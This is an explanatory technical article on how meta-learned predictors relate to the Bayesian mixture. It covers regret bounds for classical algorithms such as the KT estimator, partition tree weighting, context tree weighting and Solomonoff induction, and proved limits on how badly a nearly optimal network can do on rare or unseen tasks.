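# How meta-learned models behave outside their training distribution when no formal guarantee covers them

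## How a network is trained to learn, and what near-optimal means

Meta-learning, or learning to learn, is a branch of machine learning that aims to produce systems that can adapt to a new task from little data. In the variant used for prediction, a developer trains a single neural network on sequences from many tasks and then freezes its weights, the numbers adjusted during training. After that, the network adapts only through its memory, an internal state that depends on the sequence so far and affects the next prediction. Large language models do something similar when they continue a pattern from a few examples in a prompt, which researchers call in-context learning.

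*Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) showed that training of this kind pushes a network towards the best possible predictor on average over the training tasks. In simple settings, networks often come very close to it. That result concerns data like the training data, and researchers know much less about how networks behave on other data.

### The training loop

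A task is one source of data, such as a coin with a particular bias (its probability of heads). The training prior is the probability distribution from which the developer draws tasks. Genewein, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, describe the loop in four steps, which a computer repeats many times:

1. Clear the network's memory.
2. Draw a task from the training prior.
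3. Draw a sequence from that task, for example 100 tosses of the chosen coin.
4. Adjust the weights slightly, so that the network's prediction error on the sequence falls.

Their own coin experiments used 1,000 such adjustments, each on a batch of 256 sequences. The developer never tells the network which coin produced a sequence. Since the coin changes with every sequence, memorising one bias helps little, and training instead moves the weights towards a procedure for working out the bias from the tosses so far.

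Such a procedure needs memory. Genewein, Delétang and colleagues (2023) proved in *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* that a predictor without memory cannot in general approach the target, however large it is. For example, it would make the same forecast for the tenth toss after nine heads as after nine tails.

### The target of training

The prediction error in the loop is the log loss, which is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability the predictor assigned to the outcome, measured in bits. If a predictor gives heads a probability of 0.8, its loss is 0.32 bits when heads comes up and 2.32 bits when tails does. If it gives heads a probability of one half, its loss is 1 bit either way. The loss on a sequence is the sum of the losses on its symbols, which is nearly the length in bits of the file that a compression program would produce with those forecasts.

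Some loss is unavoidable because coin flips are random. Regret removes that part by subtracting the loss of a stated reference. Regret against the true source still includes the extra loss from having to learn which coin is being flipped, while regret against the best predictor that also has to learn this includes only the avoidable loss.

That best predictor is the Bayesian mixture, written ξ (the Greek letter xi). For a list of tasks τ with prior weights w(τ), it gives a sequence x the probability

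ξ(x) = Σ w(τ) · τ(x),

where τ(x) is the probability of the sequence under task τ. This may look like a fixed average, but it adapts. Dividing the probability of a longer sequence by that of its beginning gives the forecast for the next symbol, and this works out as the average of the tasks' forecasts, with each weight updated by Bayes' rule on the symbols so far. A task that has predicted the sequence well gains weight.

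The proof that ξ is the target is short. Drawing a task and then a sequence from it produces each sequence x with probability ξ(x), so the loop is in effect sampling from the mixture. A predictor ρ therefore has an expected training loss of Σ ξ(x) · log₂(1/ρ(x)), summed over all sequences. Subtracting the loss of ξ itself leaves

Σ ξ(x) · log₂(ξ(x)/ρ(x)) = D_KL(ξ‖ρ).

This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. It is never negative, and it is zero only when ρ equals ξ, so no other predictor can tie with ξ. The divergence is minus the average of log₂(ρ(x)/ξ(x)) over sequences drawn from ξ. Because the logarithm curve bends downwards, that average cannot exceed the logarithm of the average ratio, which is at most zero because the average ratio is at most 1. In *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, Li and Teng (2026) write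 expected loss as the entropy of ξ, which no predictor can avoid, plus D_KL(ξ‖ρ).

A real network reaches ξ only if some setting of its weights computes ξ and training finds that setting. Genewein and colleagues (2023) call these conditions realizability and convergence. (Ortega and colleagues use "realizable" for a different assumption, that the true source is among the tasks in the mixture, and either kind of realizability can hold without the other.) Nobody can tell from an architecture whether both conditions hold, and in practice they hold only approximately. In their 2026 review, *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks*, Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues attribute this to limited network size, limited training data and imperfect optimisation.

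The shortfall, D_KL(ξ‖ρ), is the approximation gap, η. A network is near-optimal when η is small. This means only that it predicts almost as well as the best predictor for one particular prior, on average over sequences from that prior.

### How test data can differ

The mixture's regret is bounded even on tasks that are rare under the training prior. By definition, ξ(x) is at least w(τ) · τ(x), so the mixture's total regret against the true source τ is at most log₂(1/w(τ)) bits, however long the sequence. For a task with a weight of one in a million, that is about 20 bits. This bound does not apply to a trained network, because η is an average over tasks. An error of 1,000 bits confined to that one task would raise the average training loss by only a thousandth of a bit, which a developer watching the loss would not notice.

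A task may also lie outside the prior, with a weight of zero. Then log₂(1/w) is infinite, and even the exact mixture has no guarantee. But a zero weight doesn't always make predictions poor. If the prior spreads evenly over all biases from 0 to 1, any single bias has probability zero, yet the mixture still predicts it well from nearby biases. Genewein and colleagues (2025) therefore limit the problem to tasks that are "substantially" novel, meaning that they require predictions unlike those for any training task.

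Finally, the sequence may be longer than any in training. The formula for ξ usually extends to any length, but the training loss scores forecasts only up to the training length, so a network could equal ξ exactly for 256 symbols and fail on the next. Li and Teng leave longer test sequences as an open problem for their theory. A change in length can also change the prior. In one of the 2023 experiments, the coin's bias jumped at hidden moments, and the likely positions of the jumps depended on the length of the whole sequence.

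It is easy to tell which of these changes has occurred with coins, but not with a language model trained on internet text, because nobody has a list of the tasks in that text. The 2026 review treats the boundary of the model's training distribution as unresolved.

### A fair coin and a predictor built for biased ones

Suppose the training prior contains two equally weighted coins, one with bias 0.2 and one with bias 0.8. The exact mixture's prediction depends only on the lead of heads over tails, and each extra head multiplies the odds in favour of the 0.8 coin by four. Now suppose the tosses come from a fair coin, which the prior rules out.

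| Lead of heads | Mixture's forecast for heads | Expected excess loss on the next toss of a fair coin (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.76 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 0.79 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.32 |

A lead for tails produces the same error in the opposite direction. The forecast is right when the counts are level, but a fair coin seldom keeps them level for long, and a lead of three is enough to put almost all of the mixture's weight on a coin with the wrong bias. More tosses don't fix this, because they only move weight back and forth between two coins that are both wrong.

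After n tosses with one face ahead by d, the mixture's regret against the fair coin is 0.322n − log₂((2^d + 2^−d)/2) bits. The subtracted term is never negative, so the regret is at most about 0.32 bits per toss, or 82 bits over 256 tosses. The average over fair-coin sequences of that length is about 71 bits, because chance usually leaves one face ahead, which makes the sequence fit one of the two biased coins a little better than an even split would. As the sequences get longer, the average total regret keeps growing, and the average per toss approaches 0.32 bits.

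The same predictor has a total regret of at most 1 bit on either of the two coins it was trained on, however long the sequence. It is exactly optimal for its prior (η = 0), so further training on those two coins would not improve it. Its loss on the 256 fair tosses comes entirely from the choice of prior. A mixture with a uniform prior over all biases would lose only about 3 bits on the same tosses.

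Feder and Urbanke (2026), in *Learning Source Structure*, trained small transformers (the architecture behind most language models) on both priors. On coins of bias 0.2 and 0.8, the network trained on the two-coin prior had a loss 2.293 bits lower over 256 predictions than the network trained on the even prior. The difference between the corresponding exact mixtures was 2.290 bits. The two-coin prior therefore lowers the loss by a little over 2 bits when it is right, but raises it by nearly 70 bits when the coin is fair.

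### Two parts of the error

The two-coin transformer was very nearly optimal. Over 4,096 test sequences from its training prior, Feder and Urbanke measured a total gap to the mixture of 0.0017 bits for 256 predictions, with a standard error of 0.0013. The network might also follow the mixture on a fair coin, and lose about 71 bits there, but the small gap does not establish this because they tested only the two training biases.

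The reason is that training rarely produces the relevant sequences. A fair coin gives between 112 and 144 heads in 256 tosses about 96 per cent of the time. A coin from the training prior has a less than one in a million billion chance of doing so, and the training run contained only 1.28 million sequences. The network has in effect never received a long, balanced sequence, so its forecasts after one barely affect η. Two networks could therefore have almost the same training loss but make very different forecasts after such a sequence. A network that gave 0.7 to the leading face would have an excess loss of 0.13 bits per toss on a fair coin, which is better than the exact mixture, while one that gave 0.99 would have an excess loss of 2.3 bits per toss.

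For any test source μ, then, the regret of a network ρ splits into two parts:

regret of ρ = average of log₂(μ(x)/ξ(x)) + average of log₂(ξ(x)/ρ(x)),

with both averages over sequences from μ. The first part comes from the prior. It is the price that even a perfect learner pays for having trained on the wrong tasks, and anyone who can compute ξ can compute it without a network. The second comes from the network's failure to match the mixture on the sequences that μ actually produces.

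The 2026 review by Genewein and colleagues makes a similar split but uses D_KL(ξ‖ρ) in place of the second average. This is correct on average over the training prior, where the two quantities are equal. For a single source outside the prior, they can differ greatly, and the second average can even be negative, as with the network that stops at 0.7. A measurement of η during training is therefore weak evidence about the second part on new data. A larger network or longer training may reduce the network's own error, but only a different prior or some device added from outside can reduce ξ's error.

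Genewein and colleagues (2023) trained several kinds of network to imitate exact algorithms for coins whose bias changes. They noted that many such algorithms come with performance guarantees and robustness bounds, but that for the trained networks "no formal guarantees can be provided". For example, the KT estimator, a simple counting rule for coins, has been proved to incur at most 5 bits of regret over 256 tosses of any coin, but no such bound has been proved for a network that copies its forecasts almost perfectly in training. It is therefore an open question how large the network's losses can become on other data, and whether anyone can find out before they occur.

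## What is proved for classical prediction algorithms

The 5-bit limit on the KT estimator is one of a family of information theory results, most of which came from research on data compression. The algorithms are Bayesian mixtures that a programmer writes out exactly, so they need no training and have no approximation gap. The proofs bound regret on every possible sequence, even one chosen by an adversary, but only relative to a stated class of sources.

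### The mixture inequality

A mixture ξ gives every sequence x a probability of at least w · τ(x), where τ is any source in the mixture and w is its weight. In terms of loss, this means that

−log₂ ξ(x) ≤ −log₂ τ(x) + log₂(1/w).

The mixture's loss therefore exceeds any member's by at most log₂(1/w) bits, even if x did not come from that member or from any random source.

With equal weights, making the class a thousand times larger raises the limit by only about 10 bits. But because the weights must sum to 1, lowering the limit for one source raises it for others.

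The limit does not cover sources outside the mixture. The mixture of 0.2 and 0.8 coins loses about 71 bits on the fair-coin tosses, but even there its loss stays within 1 bit of its better member's loss.

### One coin of unknown bias

The KT estimator, named after Krichevsky and Trofimov, uses a mixture of all possible coins. After n tosses with b heads, its probability for heads is

(b + ½)/(n + 1).

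The first forecast is 0.5, and it rises to 0.75 after one head. This rule is the exact Bayesian forecast for a prior with density 1/(π√(θ(1 − θ))) over the bias θ, which gives extra weight to biases near 0 and 1.

Because the prior is spread over a continuum, each single bias has weight zero, and the mixture inequality gives no finite limit. Willems, Shtarkov and Tjalkens (1995), in *The Context-Tree Weighting Method*, used a different argument. They divided the KT estimator's probability for a sequence by that of the best coin chosen in hindsight, and multiplied the result by √n. This quantity equals ½ after one toss, and they showed that it never falls as further tosses arrive. It follows that on every sequence of n tosses, the regret against every fixed coin is at most

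½ log₂ n + 1 bits.

For 256 tosses this bound is 5 bits. The actual regret against the best coin in hindsight runs from about 4.3 bits, when heads and tails are equally frequent, to 4.8 bits, when all the tosses are the same. *Misspecified Universal Learning* (Vituri and Feder, 2026) gives a new proof of Yuri Shtarkov's formula for the smallest worst-case regret that any predictor can achieve. The formula adds up the probabilities that each possible sequence gets from its own best coin in hindsight, then takes the logarithm of the total. For 256 tosses this minimum is about 4.4 bits, so the worst case of 4.8 bits can hardly be improved.

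The KT estimator has a good worst case, but another estimator can do better on a particular coin. On 256 tosses of a fair coin, a uniform prior over the bias has an average regret of about 3.0 bits, against 3.6 for the KT estimator. But if all 256 tosses are heads, the uniform prior's regret is 8.0 bits, and Willems and colleagues note that the uniform prior cannot have a bound like the one above.

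### A coin whose bias changes

Suppose a sequence has 128 heads followed by 128 tails. The KT estimator loses about 260 bits on it, slightly more than the 256 bits a fair coin loses. Its bound still holds, because the fair coin is the best fixed coin for this sequence. A source that switched from always heads to always tails after 128 flips would lose nothing, but the class of fixed coins doesn't include one.

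Partition Tree Weighting (PTW), which Veness, White and colleagues (2012) introduced in *Partition Tree Weighting*, extends the class to coins that change. It divides a sequence into segments by repeated halving, and uses a separate KT estimator in each segment. For a sequence x of 2^d symbols the rule is

PTW_d(x) = ½ KT(x) + ½ PTW_{d−1}(first half of x) · PTW_{d−1}(second half of x).

The first term models the whole block as flips of one coin. The second allows the coin to change at the midpoint and applies the same rule to each half. A block of one symbol cannot be split, so its probability is the KT estimator's value of ½.

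A sequence of two heads shows the effect. The KT estimator gives the sequence a probability of 3/8, while two separate estimators, one for each symbol, give it 1/4. PTW averages these to 5/16. Dividing by the probability of the first head, ½, gives a forecast of 0.625 for the second head. The KT estimator alone would forecast 0.75. PTW's forecast is closer to ½ because it allows for a change between the two symbols.

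The recursion expands to a mixture over all the partitions that halving can produce. For 256 symbols there are almost 2 × 10⁴⁵ of them, so equal weights would give each a penalty of about 150 bits. PTW instead gives a partition a weight of 2^−Γ, where Γ is the number of yes-or-no decisions about splitting needed to describe it. Partitions with few segments therefore have small penalties. The recursion also keeps the computation small because each new symbol affects only one block of each size. The total work grows as n log n and the memory as log n.

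The mixture inequality, together with the KT bound for each segment, limits the regret against any source that uses a fixed coin within each segment. The limit is

Γ + Σ (½ log₂ ℓ + 1) bits,

where the sum runs over the segments and ℓ is the length of each.

### One switch in 256 symbols

If the coin changes after symbol 128, the partition needs three decisions, one to split the whole sequence and one for each half to leave it unsplit. Its weight is therefore 1/8, which adds 3 bits to the bound. The KT estimator for each 128-symbol half adds ½ × 7 + 1 = 4.5 bits, so the bound is 3 + 9 = 12 bits.

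A change after symbol 100 requires many more bits. Halving can place a boundary there only by cutting the sequence into blocks of 64, 32, 4, 4, 8, 16 and 128 symbols, with the change between the two blocks of 4. Encoding the six splits and seven decisions not to split takes 13 bits. The seven KT estimators add another 21.5 bits, because each starts with no data.

| Position of the switch | Segments needed | Partition cost (bits) | KT cost (bits) | Total bound (bits) |
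|---|---|---|---|---|
| No switch | 1 | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| After symbol 128 | 2 | 3 | 9 | 12 |
| After symbol 64 | 3 | 5 | 12.5 | 17.5 |
| After symbol 100 | 7 | 13 | 21.5 | 34.5 |
| After symbol 101 | 9 | 15 | 23 | 38 |

These figures are upper bounds, and the actual regret can be much lower. Suppose the bias changes from 0.2 to 0.8 after symbol 100. A partition with a boundary after symbol 96 has four segments and a bound of 22.5 bits. It assigns four symbols to the wrong coin, which adds an average of 1.2 bits per symbol. PTW's average regret is therefore at most about 27 bits, because the inequality applies to every partition in the mixture and the regret cannot exceed the lowest resulting bound.

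The calculation assumes the programmer knows the sequence length in advance. Veness and colleagues proved that a version that works without this knowledge needs at most 0.585 extra bits per doubling of the length, or 4.7 bits for 256 symbols. They also proved that with k true segments the regret grows no faster than k(log n)². If the number of changes stays fixed, the regret per symbol therefore goes to zero as the sequence gets longer.

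An older method, published by Frans Willems in 1996 and later called LIN, avoids the unnecessary segments. It averages over every possible partition of the sequence, and a sequence of 256 symbols has 2²⁵⁵ partitions. It keeps one KT estimator for each possible position of the latest switch. After each symbol, it reweights the estimators by how well they predicted and moves some weight to a new estimator that starts from that point. For a sequence of n symbols, the computation grows as n² and the memory as n.

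LIN's regret against a partition P with weight w(P) is at most log₂(1/w(P)) plus the KT cost of the true segments. With a switch after symbol 100, the KT cost is about 9 bits instead of 21.5. The remaining cost depends on the prior. For comparison, a mixture that gave equal weight to the 255 possible positions of a single switch would have a regret bound of 17 bits wherever the switch fell. That is higher than PTW's 12 bits for a switch in the middle, but much lower than its 34.5 bits for a switch after symbol 100.

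Neither PTW nor LIN is better on all data. When Genewein and colleagues (2023) drew sequences from PTW's own prior, LIN had higher average regret than PTW. Veness and colleagues placed the switches at random and averaged over 50 runs. PTW had the lowest regret of the methods they tested when there were few segments, but a slower competitor had slightly lower regret when there were many. A Bayesian mixture is optimal on average only for its own prior, even when it also has a worst-case bound.

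### Sources that depend on recent symbols

Any method that treats the data as flips of a series of coins fails on some simple patterns. For example, in the 256-bit sequence 010101…, every block longer than one bit that PTW can form has equal numbers of zeros and ones. PTW's total loss is therefore at least 256 bits, which is no better than guessing.

Context tree weighting, the main subject of the 1995 paper by Willems and colleagues, covers patterns of this kind. Its class consists of sources in which the probability of the next bit depends on at most the last D bits, and the number of bits that matter can vary. One of the paper's examples has three contexts. The probability of a 1 is 0.1 if the last bit was 1, 0.3 if the last two bits were 10, and 0.5 if they were 00.

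The algorithm counts the zeros and ones that have followed each context s of up to D bits. It then combines the counts with a rule that Veness and colleagues later adapted for PTW:

P(s) = ½ KT(s) + ½ P(0s) · P(1s).

Here KT(s) is the KT estimator's probability for the bits that followed s, and 0s and 1s are the contexts that extend s one bit further back. For contexts of the full length D, P(s) is KT(s). The value for the empty context is the probability of the whole sequence. Each new bit changes the values for only D + 1 contexts, so computation time grows in proportion to the length of the sequence.

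For a source with k contexts and a sequence of n bits (with n at least k), the regret is at most

Γ + k(½ log₂(n/k) + 1) bits,

where Γ is k − 1 plus the number of contexts shorter than D. The theorem in the original paper has 2 further bits, which come from turning probabilities into a compressed file and do not apply to prediction. With D = 3 and 256 bits, the limit for the three-context source is 5 + 12.6 = 17.6 bits. A source that uses all eight contexts of length 3 has a limit of 35 bits. The algorithm does not need to be told which kind of source it faces. On the alternating sequence its regret against a perfect two-context source is at most 12 bits, where PTW loses at least 256.

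Kontoyiannis (2023), in *Context-Tree Weighting and Bayesian Context Trees*, gives a version of the bound for alphabets of any size m, with a main term of (m − 1)/2 · log₂ n bits per context. He also shows that no other method can do essentially better, even on average, and even for a small fraction of the sources in the class. The bound can still be large. For a file of 10,000 bytes, where m is 256, it is about 1,700 bits even for a model with a single context, because that model has 255 probabilities to learn.

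### All computable sources

In 1964, Ray Solomonoff proposed a mixture over a larger class, one that contains every computable source. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) gives a modern definition, which lists all sources whose probabilities a program can approximate from below, including some whose probabilities sum to less than 1. The source at position i in the list has weight 2^−K(i), where K(i), the Kolmogorov complexity of i, is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints i. Simple sources therefore start with more weight. Forecasts come from conditioning this mixture, M, on the data seen so far.

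By the mixture inequality, the regret against a computable source μ is at most K(μ) bits, apart from a constant that depends on the programming language. Solomonoff's best-known theorem expresses this as a limit on squared error. At every step, the expected excess log loss, measured with natural logarithms, is at least the sum of the squared errors in the probabilities of the two possible bits. Adding up over all steps gives

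expected total squared error ≤ K(μ) ln 2,

again apart from a constant, which *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) includes in its statement. Some authors give half this value. For example, *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity* counts only the error in the probability of a 0.

The total is finite even for an endless sequence, so large errors must become rare. If the shortest program for μ has 1,000 bits, the total for one symbol's probability is at most about 347, so on average M's forecast is off by more than 0.1 at no more than about 35,000 steps. For every computable source, the forecasts converge to the true probabilities with probability 1, a property that *Solomonoff induction* (2026) describes as universal reliability.

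No program can carry out this method, because a program can approach M's values from below but cannot compute them (Hutter, 2003, *On the Existence and Convergence of Computable Universal Priors*). Kolmogorov complexity is also uncomputable. Even someone who has a program for the sequence cannot in general find the best bound, because a shorter program might exist (*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, 2016).

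Leshem (2026), in *Universal Individual-Sequence Prediction with a Primitive-Recursive Superpredictor*, proves that no computable predictor can match all computable predictors on every sequence. Given any computable predictor, we can build a sequence by running the predictor and always choosing the bit it considers less likely. The predictor's log loss on this sequence is at least about 1 bit per symbol. But the sequence is computable, so some other program predicts it perfectly. The argument applies to any predictor that runs on a computer, including a trained network.

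Leshem offers a computable substitute that covers a smaller class, the primitive-recursive forecasters. These programs fix the number of repetitions of each loop before it begins, so they always finish. His algorithm adds them to a weighted average one at a time. Forecaster number e joins after e(e + 1)/2 symbols with a weight of 1/((e + 1)(e + 2)), and the algorithm then adjusts the weights according to performance. On every sequence, the average regret per symbol against each forecaster in the class goes to zero, with loss measured as the expected rate of wrong guesses instead of log loss. The method is only of theoretical interest because some programs in the class would take astronomically long to run.

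Solomonoff's bound also has a practical weakness, because K(μ) may be large. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) observes that nobody can bound the complexity of the data source in advance, and that this has contributed to scepticism about the method. The paper compares this bound with one that holds for every sequence and does not depend on the complexity of the source. The extra term in that second bound is the amount of information the rival predictor contains about the sequence.

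### When the source is outside the class

A class is misspecified if it does not contain the true source. The excess loss over the true source is then the divergence between that source and the nearest member of the class, plus the regret against that member. The bounds for classical algorithms limit only the regret.

For 256 tosses of a fair coin and the two-coin mixture, the first part is 82.4 bits. The second part is about −11.8 bits, because the mixture can shift between its coins while the nearest member is fixed beforehand. The total is therefore about 71 bits. The 1-bit bound on the second part is correct but almost irrelevant to the total.

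Vituri and Feder study how large the second part must be in the worst case, when the true source can be anywhere in a class larger than the reference class. They call the smallest achievable value the misspecified minimax regret. It lies between the value for a source inside the reference class and the value for arbitrary sequences. For independent draws, and under conditions on the size of the larger class, it is close to the lower of these two values. In one example, where the reference class contains bell curves with an unknown centre, the extra loss from having to learn the centre is almost the same whether the data follow a bell curve or some other distribution.

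This does not always happen. The paper also describes a case with infinitely many unknown quantities, in which regret grows as log n for sources inside the reference class but as (log n)² for sources arbitrarily close to it. Where the result does apply, it only means that learning the best available approximation is no harder than usual. That approximation can still be poor, and the optimal predictor in this theory may need to average over sources outside the reference class.

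Even Solomonoff's class can be too small. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026) discusses a sequence, constructed by Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane, in which the bits come in pairs and the second bit of each pair copies the first. An adversary chooses the first bits using M's forecasts. Although the copying rule is very simple, M's probability for the correct second bit falls short of 1 by at least a fixed amount infinitely often.

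M's errors on the copied bits are compatible with the mixture inequality, which limits only the total loss. M's class includes a source that tosses a fair coin for each first bit and then copies it. M's total loss can exceed this source's by at most a constant, so M must make up for its errors on the copies by predicting the first bits better than a fair coin would. M can therefore achieve a good total loss while repeatedly failing on the part of the data that follows a clear rule. The 2026 paper proves that a modified predictor learns such rules. That predictor relies on a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that may themselves consult it.

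### From forecasts to decisions

*Partition Tree Weighting for Non-Stationary Stochastic Bandits* (Veness, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) extends PTW to a program that repeatedly chooses between options with changing success rates. For such programs, the log₂(1/w) bound covers only the predictions of what happens next. The bound for the actions has another term, which increases at every step by log₂(1/v), where v is the current weight of the true source. This term can grow in proportion to the length of the sequence unless the true source soon gains nearly all the weight.

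Other guarantees concern losses with a fixed maximum, such as 1 for a wrong guess and 0 for a right one. Researchers usually define regret here as the predictor's loss minus the loss of the best strategy for someone who knows the true source P. A standard result limits the average regret per step over T steps to √(D/(2T)), where D is the divergence D_KL(P‖Q), in natural logarithms, between the true source and the predictor's distribution Q. If Q is a mixture that contains P with weight w, D is at most ln(1/w).

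That result is about the expected regret, and a single run could turn out much worse. Frey, Manton and Zhu (2026), in *Online Prediction of Stochastic Sequences with High Probability Regret Bounds*, prove a limit that holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

regret per step < 2√(D/(Tδ)) + 2√(2 ln(2/δ)/T).

The new bound goes to zero at the same rate in T as the older one, but becomes much weaker as the required confidence rises. For a source with a weight of one in a million and a run of 10,000 steps, the expected number of extra mistakes is at most 2.6 per cent of the steps. At 99 per cent confidence, the new bound is 81 per cent, which is almost no guarantee. Over a million steps, it falls to about 8 per cent.

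Frey and colleagues also prove that, without further assumptions, the factor of 1/√δ cannot be replaced by one that grows significantly more slowly. To show this, they construct a case in which the predictor usually makes no more mistakes than the best strategy but occasionally fails at almost every step. The divergence between the predictor's distribution and the true one can still be small if these failures are rare enough.

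## How much of a proof survives when a predictor is only nearly optimal

The classical proofs rely on the mixture inequality ξ(x) ≥ w · μ(x), where ξ is the mixture over tasks and w is the weight it gives to task μ. A trained network ρ is not guaranteed to satisfy this inequality. Its approximation gap η is the average of log₂(ξ(x)/ρ(x)) over sequences drawn from the training prior, whereas testing the network on μ means averaging the same quantity over sequences drawn from μ.

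The two averages are still connected because a share w of the training sequences comes from μ, so a network that does very badly on those sequences must have a larger gap. In October 2026, Li and Teng worked out how badly a network with a given gap can do on them.

### The bound for a single task

If a network's gap is at most η, its expected regret against any task of weight w is at most

e/(e − 1) · (log₂(1/w) + η/w) bits,

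where e/(e − 1) is about 1.58. Li and Teng state their main theorem for total squared error, which multiplies this limit by ln 2, but they prove the version in bits on the way, for every sequence length.

The exact mixture has a limit of log₂(1/w) alone. The extra term η/w is what the network would lose on μ if all its excess loss fell there, since a loss of η/w on a share w of the sequences averages out to η. That is not yet a proof, because log₂(ξ(x)/ρ(x)) is negative on some sequences, and gains on other tasks might hide a larger loss on μ. The proof deals with this by attaching labels to sequences:

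1. Draw a sequence x from the training distribution, and label it "μ" with probability w · μ(x)/ξ(x), which is the Bayesian probability that it came from μ. A share w of the sequences gets the label, and the labelled ones follow μ exactly.
2. Draw sequences from ρ instead and label them by the same rule. Call the share that gets the label r. Because the rule is the same, the divergence between the two sets of labelled and unlabelled sequences is still η.
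3. Split η into three parts, none of them negative. One comes from the difference between w and r, one from the unlabelled sequences, and one is w times the divergence between μ and ρ's labelled sequences. That divergence is therefore at most η/w.
4. Return from the labelled sequences to ρ as a whole. This adds at most log₂(1/r) bits, because ρ gives each sequence at least r times the probability that it has among the labelled ones.

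If r equals w, the total is log₂(1/w) + η/w. A smaller r makes the last step add more to the total but also uses up part of η, and the worst combination of these two effects gives the factor of 1.58.

A gap of 0.01 bits is realistic for small problems. Genewein and colleagues report in their 2026 review that networks trained on the PTW prior came within about 0.01 nats (0.014 bits) of PTW's regret over 256 symbols. With η = 0.01 bits, the bound works out as follows.

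| Weight of the task | log₂(1/w) | η/w | Bound on expected regret (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1 | 0.02 | 1.6 |
| 2⁻¹⁰ (about one in a thousand) | 10 | 10.2 | 32 |
| 2⁻¹⁵ (about one in 33,000) | 15 | 328 | 542 |
| 2⁻²⁰ (about one in a million) | 20 | 10,486 | 16,600 |

A predictor that ignores the data and always assigns probability one half loses 256 bits on 256 binary symbols. The network's bound exceeds 256 bits once the task's weight falls below about one in 15,000, so for rarer tasks the guarantee is worse than the one for guessing. The squared-error bound in the last row, about 11,500, is useless because no set of forecasts for 256 binary symbols can have a total squared error above 512.

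Narrowing the gap through better training would reduce η/w in proportion. To bring η/w down to 20 bits for a task of weight 2⁻²⁰, the gap would have to be 0.00002 bits, which is hard even to measure. When Feder and Urbanke tested their two-coin transformer on 4,096 sequences, the standard error was 0.0013 bits. At the same noise level, reducing the standard error to 0.00002 bits would take about 17 million sequences.

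### A network that fails on one task

A better proof cannot remove the η/w term. Suppose the training prior contains 2²⁰ equally likely tasks, each of which prints its own 20-bit codeword and then zeros forever. The exact mixture loses 20 bits on the codeword and nothing after it. A second predictor copies the mixture everywhere except after one particular codeword, where it gives every symbol a probability of one half.

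On the task with that codeword, the predictor loses 1 bit on each of the remaining 236 symbols of a 256-symbol sequence, which means it has failed to learn the task at all. But only one training sequence in a million begins with the codeword, so the failure adds just 0.0002 bits to η. A predictor with a gap of 0.01 bits could fail this way on 44 of the tasks.

The whole 0.01 bits could also come from errors on one task. If the sequence had no length limit, the predictor could guess for 10,485 symbols before it recovered. With only 236 symbols left, it could lose almost as much by confidently predicting the wrong symbol each time, giving the correct one a probability of 2⁻⁴⁴.

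Li and Teng use the same construction for any task that always prints the same sequence. Let y be the beginning of that sequence, and let q be the mixture's probability for y. If the predictor guesses at the N steps after y, it adds at most q · N bits to the gap, because only a share q of training sequences begins with y and each guess adds at most 1 bit of loss. A gap of η therefore allows η/q guesses. Since the task itself always prints y, q is at least w, so η/q is at most η/w. It comes close to that limit when almost no other task prints y.

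This is the worst network that a given η allows, and training may be unlikely to produce it. A network that has learned a million codewords has probably learned a general procedure for them, and its errors may be spread thinly over many tasks. But the size of the gap is not enough to rule out a concentrated failure, and a test on a few thousand random training sequences would almost certainly miss one.

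### The average over training tasks

The result is very different for error averaged over tasks. Li and Teng prove that the network's squared error, averaged according to the training prior, equals the exact mixture's average error plus the squared difference between the two predictors' forecasts, which is at most η ln 2. In log loss, the network's excess over the mixture is exactly the gap at the tested length.

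The proof uses the fact that ξ's forecast is a weighted average of the tasks' forecasts. Suppose two tasks are equally plausible and forecast 0.2 and 0.8 for heads, so that ξ forecasts 0.5, while the network forecasts 0.6. The network's average squared distance from the two tasks is 0.10. Of this, 0.09 is the spread of the tasks around their average, which is also ξ's average squared distance from them. The other 0.01 is the squared distance between the network and ξ. Summing these distances over all points in all sequences gives the theorem.

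In the codeword example, a network that fails completely on 44 of about a million tasks incurs 236 extra bits of loss on each, which averages to 0.0099 bits per task. Averaging the single-task bound η/w gives a much looser bound, because each task contributes w · η/w = η and the total is η times the number of tasks. That total is over 10,000 bits here, and infinite for an infinite list of tasks.

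The result depends on the error measure, and it fails for the squared Hellinger distance, which compares the square roots of probabilities. In an example from Li and Teng, one task always prints 1 and has a weight of 0.75, and the other always prints 0. The exact mixture's first forecast gives a 1 probability 0.75, but a forecast of 0.9 has the lowest average Hellinger error. A network that starts at 0.74 has a gap of only 0.0004 bits, yet its average Hellinger error is about 0.004 higher than the mixture's. The ratio of this excess to the gap keeps growing as the network's forecast moves from 0.74 toward 0.75, so no fixed multiple of η can bound the excess.

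Li and Teng suggest that the contrast between averages and single tasks helps explain why language models do well on benchmarks, which combine many tasks, but fail badly on rare tasks. They point to similar findings about distillation, in which developers train a small network to imitate a larger one. The small network can do well on average but much worse than the larger one on under-represented groups. The explanation is plausible, but the theorem covers only averages that use the training weights, and benchmark designers choose their own mix of tasks.

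### When the test prior differs from the training prior

A further theorem covers other mixes. Let w′ be the test prior, and suppose that it gives no task more than C times its training weight. Let ξ′ be the Bayesian mixture for w′, which is the best possible predictor on average for the new mix. The network's average regret then exceeds that of ξ′ by at most

1.58 · (log₂ C + Cη) bits.

If the test prior equals the training prior, C is 1 and the bound is just a small multiple of η. If the test uses a single task, C is 1/w and the bound reduces to the single-task bound.

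For squared error, the proof compares ξ′ with ξ, then ξ with ρ. Since ξ gives every sequence at least 1/C of the probability that ξ′ gives it, the divergence between ξ′ and ξ is at most log₂ C. For the same reason, moving from training sequences to test sequences can multiply the squared difference between ξ and ρ by at most C. A version of the triangle inequality then combines the two distances. The result in bits follows from the labelling argument, with ξ′ in place of μ.

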